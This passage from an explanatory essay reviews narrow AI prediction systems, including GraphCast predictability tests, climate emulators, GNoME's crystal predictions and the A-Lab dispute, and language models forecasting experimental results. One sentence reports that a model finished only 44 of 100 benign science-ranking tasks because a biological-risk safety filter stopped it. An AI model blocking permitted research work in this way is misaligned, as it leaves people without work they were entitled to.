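Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the actual weather, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere, and on average they cut the squared error at ten days by 86%. In 61 of the cases, run with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts kept practical skill for 27.5 days.

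Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because finding the right starting state required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim concluded only that such starting states exist. They took this as a sign that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for at least 30 days, and that tiny errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought.

But the changes may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast instead of correcting the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. GraphCast also lacks the rapid growth of tiny errors that Selz and Craig found in physical simulations, so it is a questionable tool for showing that such growth doesn't matter.

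A follow-up study, Vonich and Hakim's *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthened this doubt. It kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's parameters for each forecast, which improved the ten-day forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had. Even an adjustment with just 1,536 trainable numbers, about 0.004% of the model's total, cut the ten-day error by 71%. Because both kinds of change work about equally well, a better fit doesn't show which one corrected a real mistake.

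Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Averaged over ten days, GraphCast's improvement from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. The improvement shared by both models is more likely to reflect real errors in the starting state, though the models may have some flaws in common. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit of predictability.

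### Climate emulators and warmer worlds

Seasonal forecasts depend more on the ocean than forecasts for the next few weeks do. ForecastWatch's *Machine Learning Seasonal Forecasting Capability* describes research led by Britain's Met Office, which tested a model called ACE2 from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers started winter forecasts around November 1 and assumed that any unusual warmth or cold in the sea would persist. Over 23 winters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure pattern that largely determines whether northern Europe has a mild or a cold winter. That correlation accounts for only about 22% of the variation between winters. ACE2's skill varied around the world in a similar way to that of a leading physical model.

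ACE2 is also a climate emulator, a machine-learning model that can simulate the atmosphere for decades. It can simulate about 1,500 years in a day of computing. Google's NeuralGCM, published in 2024, combines a conventional calculation of large-scale air movements with a neural network that handles clouds and other small-scale processes. In their standard long simulations, both models take sea surface temperature and sea ice extent as inputs, and ACE2 also takes carbon dioxide concentration.

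ACE2 reproduces the warming of the past 80 years, but the sea temperatures it receives as input already include most of that warming. A projection for 2080 would need sea temperatures for 2080, which would have to be predicted rather than measured.

Results for warmer climates are mixed. NeuralGCM responded much as physical models do when its developers raised sea temperatures by 1 or 2°C, but not when they raised them by 4°C. ACE2 responded unrealistically when its developers changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately. One likely reason is that the two rose together in the historical record, so the network had little chance to learn their separate effects. Thomas Rackow and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of AIFS in a simulated climate 2.9°C warmer than before industrialization. All three still made skillful short-range forecasts, but two drifted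 toward the cooler climate of their training data.

More varied training data can help. Spencer Clark and colleagues coupled ACE2 to a simple model of the ocean's surface, so it no longer needed sea temperatures as an input, and trained it on physical simulations with different amounts of carbon dioxide. The coupled model accurately predicted the patterns of warming and rainfall at a concentration that was not in its training data. But when they suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the simulated atmosphere adjusted far too quickly and violated the conservation of energy. Knowledge of economics would not correct these physical errors.

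### Emissions as an outside input

Even a perfect emulator would need to know how much carbon dioxide the air will contain, and over decades this depends mainly on people. The Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya broke down emissions from energy use into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO₂ per unit of energy.

Suppose that over 50 years the population grows by 20%, income per person doubles and energy per unit of income halves. If CO₂ per unit of energy falls by a quarter, emissions end up at 1.2 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.9 times today's level. If it falls by three quarters, they end up at 0.3 times today's level. How far it falls depends on the price of solar panels, elections, wars and many other things that weather stations don't record.

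Climate scientists handle this with scenarios. Economists and energy researchers describe several consistent ways that population, technology and policy could develop, and calculate the emissions for each. Climate models then predict the warming that would follow. The table shows the best estimates from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in degrees above the average for 1850–1900.

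| Scenario | 2021–2040 | 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low emissions | 1.5°C | 1.4°C |
| Low | 1.5°C | 1.8°C |
| Intermediate | 1.5°C | 2.7°C |
| High | 1.5°C | 3.6°C |
| Very high | 1.6°C | 4.4°C |

The choice of emissions scenario makes almost no difference to projected warming over the next two decades. By the end of the century it makes a difference of 3°C, which is more than the uncertainty about the physics within any single scenario.

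Scenarios do keep the climate model's task narrow. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from a subsidized coal plant or an illegal one, so a model that has the concentration learns almost nothing more from the politics behind it. Input sufficiency holds again, but only because somebody else has supplied the future value of an input. The probability of a given warming T is

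P(T) = Σ P(T | s) P(s),

summed over the scenarios s. Climate models estimate the first factor. The second is a judgment about human societies, and the IPCC's assessment assigned no probabilities to its scenarios.

A government deciding how far to cut emissions wants to know what each choice would lead to, not which choice an outsider expects it to make. A forecast of those outcomes is complete for this purpose, and a narrow system could in principle become extremely good at making it.

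An engineer designing a sea wall to last until 2100 cannot control the world's emissions, so also needs the second factor. Here the scenarios do leave a hard part of the problem to others, whose judgments change with events. While planning the next round of international climate simulations, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues concluded that emissions as high as in the old "very high" scenario had become implausible, because of climate policies, recent emission trends and cheaper renewable energy. An emulator would not have reached this conclusion from any amount of training on atmospheric data.

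The whole-world claim is therefore much more plausible for a system that has to predict the actual temperature in 2100. Such a system would have to model economies, governments and even the effect of its own forecasts, since climate projections are one reason governments cut emissions.

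## GNoME: predicting stable crystals

Google DeepMind judged GNoME, its system for finding new inorganic crystals, mainly by comparing its predictions with another calculation rather than with experiments. Batteries, computer chips and solar panels depend on such crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced that GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. Chemists soon disputed how many were new, could exist or would be useful.

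### Energy and the convex hull

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Chemists compare energies per atom, in electronvolts (eV) or thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and set the pure elements at zero. Suppose two imaginary elements, A and B, form a known compound AB with an energy of −0.40 eV per atom, and a search proposes two new compounds, A₂B at −0.28 eV and A₃B at −0.25 eV.

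Each of them has to be lower in energy than any mixture of known substances with the same atoms. For A₂B, the rival is one atom of A plus one unit of AB, which averages (0 − 2 × 0.40) / 3 = −0.267 eV. For A₃B, it is two atoms of A plus one unit of AB, which averages −0.200 eV. A₂B is lower than its rival by 13 meV and A₃B by 50 meV, so both look stable. But the new compounds also compete with each other. One unit of A₃B and one of AB contain the same atoms as two units of A₂B, and their average energy is

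[4 × (−0.25) + 2 × (−0.40)] / 6 = −0.300 eV.

That is 20 meV lower than A₂B, which would therefore tend to break down. Only A₃B is stable.

On a graph of energy against the share of B, the stable compounds are the corners of the convex hull, a line stretched tight beneath all the points. A compound's height above the hull is the energy that its atoms would release by rearranging. DeepMind's two totals differ for the same reason that A₂B failed. About 2.2 million crystals were below the hull of previously known compounds, but only 381,000 were on the hull redrawn to include the new crystals.

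### A billion candidates

The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the quantum mechanics of the electrons in a material. Chemists have used DFT to find powerful magnets and new superconductors, but it is too slow to search billions of candidates. GNoME estimates the same energies much faster, so researchers can run DFT only on the most promising crystals.

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, generated candidate crystals in two ways. The first method swapped some of the elements in a known crystal for similar ones. Common versions of this method replace every atom of an element at once, but GNoME's version can also replace only some of them, which turns A₂B₂O₆ into a crystal with two different metals in place of B. The swaps produced more than a billion candidates, and 232,477 of the 381,000 stable crystals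 trace back to a partial swap. The second method started from a chemical formula alone. If a network rated the formula promising, a program tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

To estimate a crystal's energy, GNoME treats each atom as a node and links it to every atom within 4 Å. The network receives only the element at each node and the length of each link. As in GraphCast, the nodes pass messages along the links, usually for three rounds, and the network then converts the combined result into an energy. Ten separately trained networks estimate each candidate's energy at 20 volumes, from 80% to 120% of the original, because the new atoms may take up more or less room.

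The researchers trained the first networks on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory runs. The networks' average error was 21 meV per atom, more than the margin by which A₂B looked stable in the example. The researchers then ran DFT on the best candidates and added the results to the training data. They also used the newly found stable crystals as starting points for more swaps. After six rounds, the error had fallen to 11 meV per atom.

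At the start, DFT calculations confirmed fewer than 6% of the crystals that the networks picked as stable. By the end, they confirmed more than 80%, or 33% when the networks were given only a chemical formula. The rate in an earlier search was about 1%. The networks also worked for crystals of five or more elements, although their training data included none with more than four.

The alternatives to GNoME were other computer searches, which people guided with chemical intuition. Between 2021 and 2023, all other groups together raised the number of known stable crystals from 35,000 to 48,000. GNoME's total is far larger, but both totals count crystals that are stable according to DFT calculations.

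### The A-Lab and its critics

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, a team in Berkeley published results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tries to make predicted crystals. Its researchers took their targets from the Materials Project and checked the calculated stability against DeepMind's data, so the A-Lab was not a direct test of GNoME.

They first excluded compounds that contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, already appeared in a standard handbook or a large collection of published recipes, or would react with air. For each remaining target, a program trained on 33,343 published recipes suggested ingredients by analogy with similar compounds. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. If software judged that the target made up less than half of the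 sample, the A-Lab could try another recipe.

The original article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none was new. They reanalyzed the X-ray data and found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds they counted as full successes. In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the measured pattern very badly. In 24, the data did not distinguish the predicted crystal from a known, disordered one. By their count, the A-Lab had correctly made three of its 58 targets, all of which other researchers had already reported.

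Disorder matters because similar metals often share positions in a crystal at random, whereas DFT calculations usually give each metal its own positions. Leeman and colleagues think that about two thirds of the claimed successes were known disordered compounds. Five of them are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

Heat favors disorder. If two metals in equal amounts mix at random, each shared position lowers the crystal's free energy by kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C, a temperature that the A-Lab used for at least one sample, this comes to

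0.110 eV × 0.693 = 0.076 eV.

If one atom in five occupies such a position, the gain from disorder is 15 meV per atom. That would outweigh a 10 meV advantage for an ordered arrangement in DFT. Standard DFT calculations compare crystals at absolute zero, where the gain disappears.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, told *Nature* in 2025 that making a disordered version of a predicted compound normally counts as a success. Leeman and colleagues reject that standard because disorder can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. In January 2026, the A-Lab team conceded the point about novelty in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), explaining that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They had checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, but the other four were inconclusive. They also removed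 a compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

The article is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) and reports 36 successes from 57 targets. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, so it deserves more weight than the original automated one. But it still counts disordered versions of the targets as successes, and many of the samples contain prominent by-products.

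Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, which a stability calculation doesn't take into account. For three others, the calculated stability was probably wrong. DFT puts LaMnO₃ 120 meV above the hull, although chemists have often made it. This error probably made a related target, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable, and every attempt to make that target produced LaMnO₃ instead. Across all 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between calculated stability and success in the laboratory, though they had chosen only targets that DFT rated stable or nearly stable.

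### New, credible and useful

The experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri assessed GNoME's predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024). They argued that a predicted material should be new, possible to make and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that met all three criteria.

To test for novelty, they randomly picked ten of the 384,870 entries in DeepMind's list and found a known crystal with a matching structure type for each. Most of the predictions differed because they gave similar metals, such as zirconium and hafnium, separate positions. Ten is a small sample, but the full list has the same peculiarity. Separating similar atoms makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types in the list, which cover about a third of it, all lack a center of symmetry. Only one such type is among the 24 most common in the main database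 of experimental crystals, where it accounts for 1%.

The chemist Johannes Margraf and colleagues later trained a model on measured crystals to recognize which compounds are likely to be disordered. According to Nature, it classed 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable crystals as disordered. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the GNoME paper who has since left DeepMind, accepts that many of them probably are, and describes GNoME as a signpost to compounds worth investigating.

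Some entries are also chemically implausible. One has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, and much of the fluorine forms separate molecules inside the crystal. Even so, Cheetham and Seshadri found the overall compositions credible, which gave them confidence in the underlying approach.

Cheetham and Seshadri were more critical of the compounds' usefulness. The list has 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute amounts. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, the two groups make up about 11% of the list. DeepMind had also highlighted 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that these rely on ions such as telluride and iodide, which let lithium move easily but are not stable enough for use in a battery.

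Silicon Republic reports that DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper. Its best evidence is that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. GNoME used databases saved in 2021, so it predicted many of these crystals without having data on them. But the 736 figure includes only successes, and nobody knows how many of the other predicted crystals chemists could make.

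By a rough calculation, between 51,000 and 64,000 of the 381,000 crystals might be both stable and ordered as predicted. When Merchant and colleagues repeated some calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, 84% of the crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable. The estimate assumes that this rate holds for the whole list, that only 16% to 20% of the stable crystals are ordered as predicted, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The estimate is still slightly more than the 48,000 stable crystals that other groups had found by 2023, although disorder would shrink that total too. Some of the remaining crystals might also be impossible to make.

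### Newer models and the first crystals

Google DeepMind enlarged its list to more than 520,000 materials in August 2024 by adding those within 1 meV per atom of the hull. By then other groups had a common test for models like GNoME. Riebesell (2023), in *Matbench Discovery*, ranked them by how well they pick out stable crystals, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

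Precision is the share of the model's picks that are stable, and recall is the share of all stable crystals that it finds. The best score in the first ranking was 0.82, which a model would get with 80% precision and 84% recall. The leading models in that ranking predicted the forces between atoms as well as the energy, and their top 10,000 picks contained up to six times as many stable crystals as a random selection.

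Researchers have continued to test newer models on this benchmark, which has 257,000 candidate crystals. *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports a family of models with an especially good balance of accuracy and speed. The benchmark's answers also come from DFT, so a higher score means closer agreement with DFT.

Other models are intended to design materials for a purpose. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with properties the user requests. MIT News (2025) reports that models from Google, Microsoft and Meta have helped researchers design tens of millions of materials, but that the models have difficulty with exotic quantum properties such as superconductivity. A project involving Meta predicted that more than 100 porous materials would bind carbon dioxide strongly enough to help remove it from the air. Berend Smit, a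 computational chemist in Lausanne, told Nature that the materials were not viable for that purpose.

Chemists have deliberately made a few of the predicted crystals. DeepMind says GNoME's structures helped guide the synthesis of several new cesium compounds that might be useful in electronics or energy storage. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a team that narrowed an AI system's predictions to six candidates and reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. The team had ruled out rare elements, although the A-Lab's list of exceedingly rare elements included ruthenium.

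These new compounds are not yet products in use. It is too early to judge the models by that, because a new material takes an average of 20 years to leave the laboratory, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

### Agreement with a calculation

GNoME is an almost perfect case of input sufficiency. DFT calculates a crystal's energy from the types and positions of its atoms, and GNoME receives the same information. The only other things that affect the result are the settings of the calculation, which the researchers kept fixed, so H(Y|X) is practically zero.

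This also makes GNoME weaker evidence against the whole-world claim than AlphaFold, which was tested blind against experimental results. A defender of the claim can say that GNoME mastered a calculation rather than a real-world domain, much as a chess program masters an abstract game. GraphCast also learned from partly calculated data, but forecasters can check its predictions against measurements from weather stations.

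Further training on DFT results would make GNoME agree with DFT more closely, but it would not correct DFT's errors. A large search can make those errors more prominent. Among a billion candidates, many will look stable only because DFT underestimates their energy, and the search selects them. Merchant and colleagues repeated calculations with a more accurate form of DFT partly to guard against this. That check could not detect disorder, because it also assumed ordered crystals.

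Predicting which crystals chemists can make would require accounting for disorder, temperature and reaction speeds, all of which belong to physics and chemistry. Whether a crystal is useful depends partly on people, who care about its price, safety and alternatives. The A-Lab's researchers partly addressed this by giving their software a list of elements to avoid. Such a list would also have removed GNoME's actinium compounds, without any model of the economy. Forecasting which new material battery makers will adopt would require much more, including knowledge of supply chains, regulations and competing technologies.

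## Language models that predict the results of experiments

AlphaFold, GraphCast and GNoME each learned from one kind of data. Large language models learn from a very wide range of text, and on some tests they also predict scientific results better than experts. This skill might depend on the breadth of their training text, as the whole-world claim would suggest, or on the much smaller part of that text that is relevant.

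### Real and altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, BrainBench. It uses 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, all published in 2023. A neuroscientist wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases." Test-takers have to pick the real abstract. The human test-takers were 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and academic staff.

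The language models did not have to answer in words. The researchers calculated how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ],

where n is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Suppose two 200-word abstracts differ in one word, and the model gives "increases" a probability of 30% and "decreases" 10%. If all the other probabilities are equal, the first version's perplexity is lower by a factor of 3^(1/200), or about half a percent, and that settles the choice.

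Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Even neuroscientists in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on an abstract were right only 66.2% of the time. If every answer is treated as equally confident, the neuroscientists' answers removed about 0.05 bits of the one bit of uncertainty in each choice, and the models' answers removed about 0.31. The models were therefore superhuman in the sense that they beat individual specialists, though at an artificial task.

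The real abstracts might have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues looked for text that an ordinary compression program can't shrink much but that a model predicts easily, which suggests memorization. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in BrainBench. They also didn't find it in articles that were definitely in one model's training data, so the check could miss a paper that appeared there only once. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, which were less likely to have appeared in draft before training ended.

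The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the background and methods too. This doesn't quite show that they could have predicted the result before the experiment, because scientists write the background of an abstract after they know what they found, and what they choose to mention may contain clues to the result.

### A model that read only neuroscience

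*Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on breadth. A small model with 124 million parameters, trained only on 1.3 billion word fragments of neuroscience text, matched the human experts on BrainBench. The training text excluded the test abstracts, so this is also the strongest control for memorization.

Broad training is therefore unnecessary for expert-level performance on this task. The general models scored higher, but they were also far larger and were trained on far more text, so the comparison can't show how much of their lead came from broader training. Extra training on neuroscience improved one of them, the seven-billion-parameter Mistral, by 3%.

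*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also did well on BrainBench. These models can evidently learn statistical patterns in scientific writing without reading it as a person does.

A model trained only on neuroscience papers is narrow in subject, but its data are very different from AlphaFold's. Many of the papers are about human behavior, and all of them contain the kind of clues about their authors that MIRI's plan for a medical AI would filter out. The small model's results show that a system can match neuroscientists at this task without general knowledge, but not that it could do so without learning anything about people.

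### Results published after training

Later tests describe an experiment without showing the finished abstract. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple choice, and others asked for a number or an explanation. The models, which had no web access, got 14% to 26% right, and experts answering questions in their own specialties got about 20%.

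The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They got about 80% right when they rated an outcome as very predictable without an experiment, and about 5% when they rated it as unpredictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. On BrainBench, though, models were more often right when they were more confident. This may be because BrainBench measured confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas SciPredict asked them to rate it in words.

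SciPredict's best models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now about a year old. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer ones as agents that can search the web, write programs and run calculations for up to eight hours. An agent receives the description of a set of experiments and ranks them by a measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. The score is the rank correlation

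ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and true rank and n is the number of experiments. If an agent ranks five experiments correctly except that it moves the lowest result up to fourth place, one experiment is off by three ranks and three are off by one. The score is 1 − 6 × 12 / 120 = 0.4.

That was also the median score on the 100 tasks drawn from published papers. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.478 after an adjustment for the tasks it did not complete. It finished only 44, mainly because a safety filter for biological risk stopped it. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431 at its medium effort setting. Its score may be a little low because Tu and colleagues used its trial results to help choose tasks of suitable difficulty.

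Another 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments, so no model could have read the answers. Twelve of the 13 model setups still ranked the results better than chance. Their skill varied widely with the property. All 13 scored between 0.89 and 0.95 at ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but between −0.55 and 0.07 at ranking similar electrolytes by the range of voltages they withstand. Tu and colleagues compared the models with random rankings, not with chemists, so these scores can't show whether the models are superhuman.

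### Experiments on people

Knowledge of the wider world should matter more when the experiment is about people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how different people would respond to each version of a survey, then used the differences between the average simulated responses to predict the effects. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

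*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026) tested language models on results that came out after their training data ended. The models read researchers' published study plans, without web access, and predicted the effects. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on a test with a standard deviation of 100 points. Predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Many of the true effects were close to zero, which makes small errors easier to achieve, but the model's average squared error was also 47% lower than that of always predicting zero.

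A study plan is a poor example of input sufficiency. It may state that parents will receive a text message about school attendance, but not how busy the parents are or how much they trust the school. A language model can supply some of this from what it has read. In the notation from the rain example, W, much of which is about people, improves the prediction a great deal here.

Specialized training still improves predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 2.9 million individual responses from past experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the real distribution of answers 26% better than before the extra training, and 13% better than those of GPT-4o, a general model. But the model they trained also started as a general model, and all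 its specialized data were about people.

### Broad and specialized models on the same task

Biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter thousands of genes, usually one in each cell, and find out which ones affect, for example, whether a cell survives a drug. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gave various systems a written description of such an experiment and asked for the 100 genes most likely to have an effect. A random list scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

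| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, a general language model | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4, a general language model | 0.147 |
| The genes that mattered most often in earlier experiments of the same type | 0.133 |
| Biomni, an agent with biology tools | 0.108 |
| A neural network trained on earlier experiments | 0.057 |
| C2S-Scale, a language model trained on data from single cells | 0.036 |

The general models clearly beat the specialized ones. However, a simple count of past results did almost as well, so much of what the general models had learned may just be which genes matter in many experiments. The comparison also favored the general models because the version of C2S-Scale tested had only two billion parameters and the neural network had only 1,349 training examples.

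Memory probably helped the general models too. Gemini did better on experiments that other scientists had cited more often, and on 19 recent experiments the language models lost more of their accuracy than the neural network did, although the best of them stayed ahead of it. When an experiment had been run twice, the results of one run predicted the other's almost twice as well as Gemini did, so even the general models were far from the limit of what can be predicted.

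*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested a related task in which a system chooses some genes, receives the results and then chooses more. General models were especially good sources of initial biological knowledge, but systems trained specifically for the task made better use of new results. Broad knowledge seems to help most when relevant data are scarce, and AlphaFold had far more data to learn from.

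### Training a language model on proteins

Learning one science might also make a model better at other things. *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters.

General language models are very bad at writing protein structures directly. Qwen was given a protein's sequence, along with related sequences and structures where available, and had to write one set of coordinates for each residue. Its average TM-score over 334 proteins was 0.046, where a score above 0.5 usually means the fold is right. Training Qwen on proteins and adding a small network to turn its internal data into coordinates raised the score to 0.169. Four other general models that wrote coordinates directly all scored below 0.169. But a similar network attached to the original Qwen reached 0.174,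 so the improvement came from the added network, not from the training on proteins.

Training a language model on protein structures also improved its performance on other tasks. Liu and colleagues used the structures of 1,000 proteins to generate 12 multiple-choice questions about each, such as whether two residues are within 8 Å of each other. They trained Qwen, with an added network, to answer these questions and produce accurate coordinates, then removed the network and tested the language model alone. Its average score on ten benchmarks of spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning rose from 45.09% to 48.33%.

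The improvement might have come from practice at answering multiple-choice questions, so Liu and colleagues trained three other versions for the same number of steps.

| Training | Average on the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.09% |
| Real protein structures | 48.33% |
| Same questions, with answers from a hidden random shape | 46.01% |
| Copying an answer supplied with the question | 45.01% |
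| Same questions, with answers from other proteins | 44.82% |

The three alternatives did not include training on coordinates, but this hardly matters, because training on the real protein questions alone raised the average by 3.22 percentage points. The model evidently learned something from correct answers about real proteins that it did not learn from practicing the format.

Whether the model learned to reason better is less clear. In one task about assembling cubes, the original Qwen chose answer D on 79 of 80 questions, although D was never correct. Training raised its score from 1.25% to 50%, perhaps partly because it stopped defaulting to D. The researchers examined two spatial benchmarks for such problems. Qwen's average score on the other eight benchmarks still rose by 2.77 points. Training on the same questions raised the average score of Google's Gemma model by only 0.07 points.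 Liu and colleagues leave open whether the training taught reusable reasoning, made the model use existing abilities more reliably or fitted it better to the answer format.

This result is some evidence that improvement in one field can bring wider improvement, as MIRI's argument assumes. It bears only weakly on purely narrow systems, because Qwen was already a general model that could read the benchmark questions and answer many of them before the protein training. AlphaFold cannot read or answer such questions, and nothing in this experiment suggests that more protein data would enable it to. The ten benchmarks also do not test what a model knows about its own situation. The result matters more to a developer who trains a general model on one science and expects its other abilities to stay the same.

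### Agents that use narrow predictors

A general model that can run a program to predict protein structures doesn't have to predict them itself. In 2025, James Zou's group at Stanford and its collaborators described the Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents that designed nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. One agent led the team, others acted as specialists, and a human researcher gave general guidance.

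The agents decided to modify existing nanobodies and chose three tools. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, scored possible mutations. A version of AlphaFold 2 predicted how each mutant would bind to the virus's spike protein, and the physics program Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. The agents wrote the code that connected these steps. In laboratory tests, two of the 92 nanobodies the team designed bound better to a recent variant while still binding to the original virus.

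In the Virtual Lab, the language model supplies knowledge of the wider world, including how a virus can change and make old treatments less useful, which software exists, and how a research team divides its work. AlphaFold receives only sequences and is as narrow inside this system as it was on its own. The system as a whole still has the language model's broad knowledge, so the narrowness of its tools does little to limit it.

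Broad knowledge doesn't guarantee good use of tools. The agents in Science Prediction Universe could run quantum-chemistry programs, which also turn a fixed kind of input into a fixed kind of output, though they are not trained models. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ranked 13 versions of a copper-catalyzed reaction that differed only in one additive. It worked for 6.6 hours, revised its ranking twice and scored 0.75, which a random ranking would very rarely achieve.

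Many other runs failed. Tu and colleagues examined 227,103 tool uses and found no type of method associated with higher scores. Unsuccessful agents often calculated something convenient that did not determine the measured result, or abandoned a good early ranking because of an unchecked assumption. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium effort, without improving its score. These agents mostly lacked the judgment to choose the right calculation, and that judgment depends more on knowledge of chemistry and biology than of people.

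## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and whether they refute the claim

Some narrow prediction systems have beaten the leading experts in their field, while others have beaten only earlier software.

| System | Input | Who prepared it | Output | Whom or what it beat | Where accuracy falls | What work remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | A protein's sequence and its relatives | Biologists who sequenced the genes | Positions of atoms | Expert groups, in a blind test | Few relatives, mutants, fold switchers | Finding out what the protein does |
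| AlphaFold 3 | Sequences and a ligand's atoms and bonds | Biologists and chemists | The protein with the ligand in place | Docking programs | Unfamiliar pockets and poses | Turning a ligand into a safe, effective drug |
| GraphCast | Two recent states of the atmosphere | Weather agencies, using physical models | Ten days of global weather | ECMWF's main simulation | Stratosphere, fine detail at long lead times | Deciding what to do about the weather |
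| DeepMind's cyclone model | Recent global weather | Weather agencies, using physical models | A storm's track and strength | The National Hurricane Center, on tracks | Strength, compared with track | Warnings and evacuations |
| Probabilistic bias correction | Another model's forecasts, recent observations | ECMWF | Odds for the third and fourth weeks ahead | ECMWF's corrected physical ensemble | Precipitation | Decisions by farmers and power companies |
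| GNoME | Elements and positions of atoms | A program that altered known crystals | A crystal's energy | Earlier computer searches | Disordered crystals | Making the crystal and finding a use for it |
| Small neuroscience language model | Two versions of an abstract | Neuroscientists | The likelier version | Nobody, but it matched neuroscientists | Larger general models score higher | Running the experiment |

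### Conditions behind the successes

In most of these cases, the input contained nearly everything anyone could have known about the target. The developers also had many examples with known answers, such as 100,000 protein structures or 39 years of weather. A fixed score measured how far off each prediction was. The prediction also did not affect the target; for example, forecasting a hurricane does not change its path.

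When one of these conditions fails, the remedy is often more science, such as more chemistry for proteins that switch folds, more varied structures for ligands, and laboratory results for new crystals. A model of people would help when the target reacts to the prediction, as drivers react to a traffic forecast, or when the input leaves out human circumstances, as the plan for a social experiment does.

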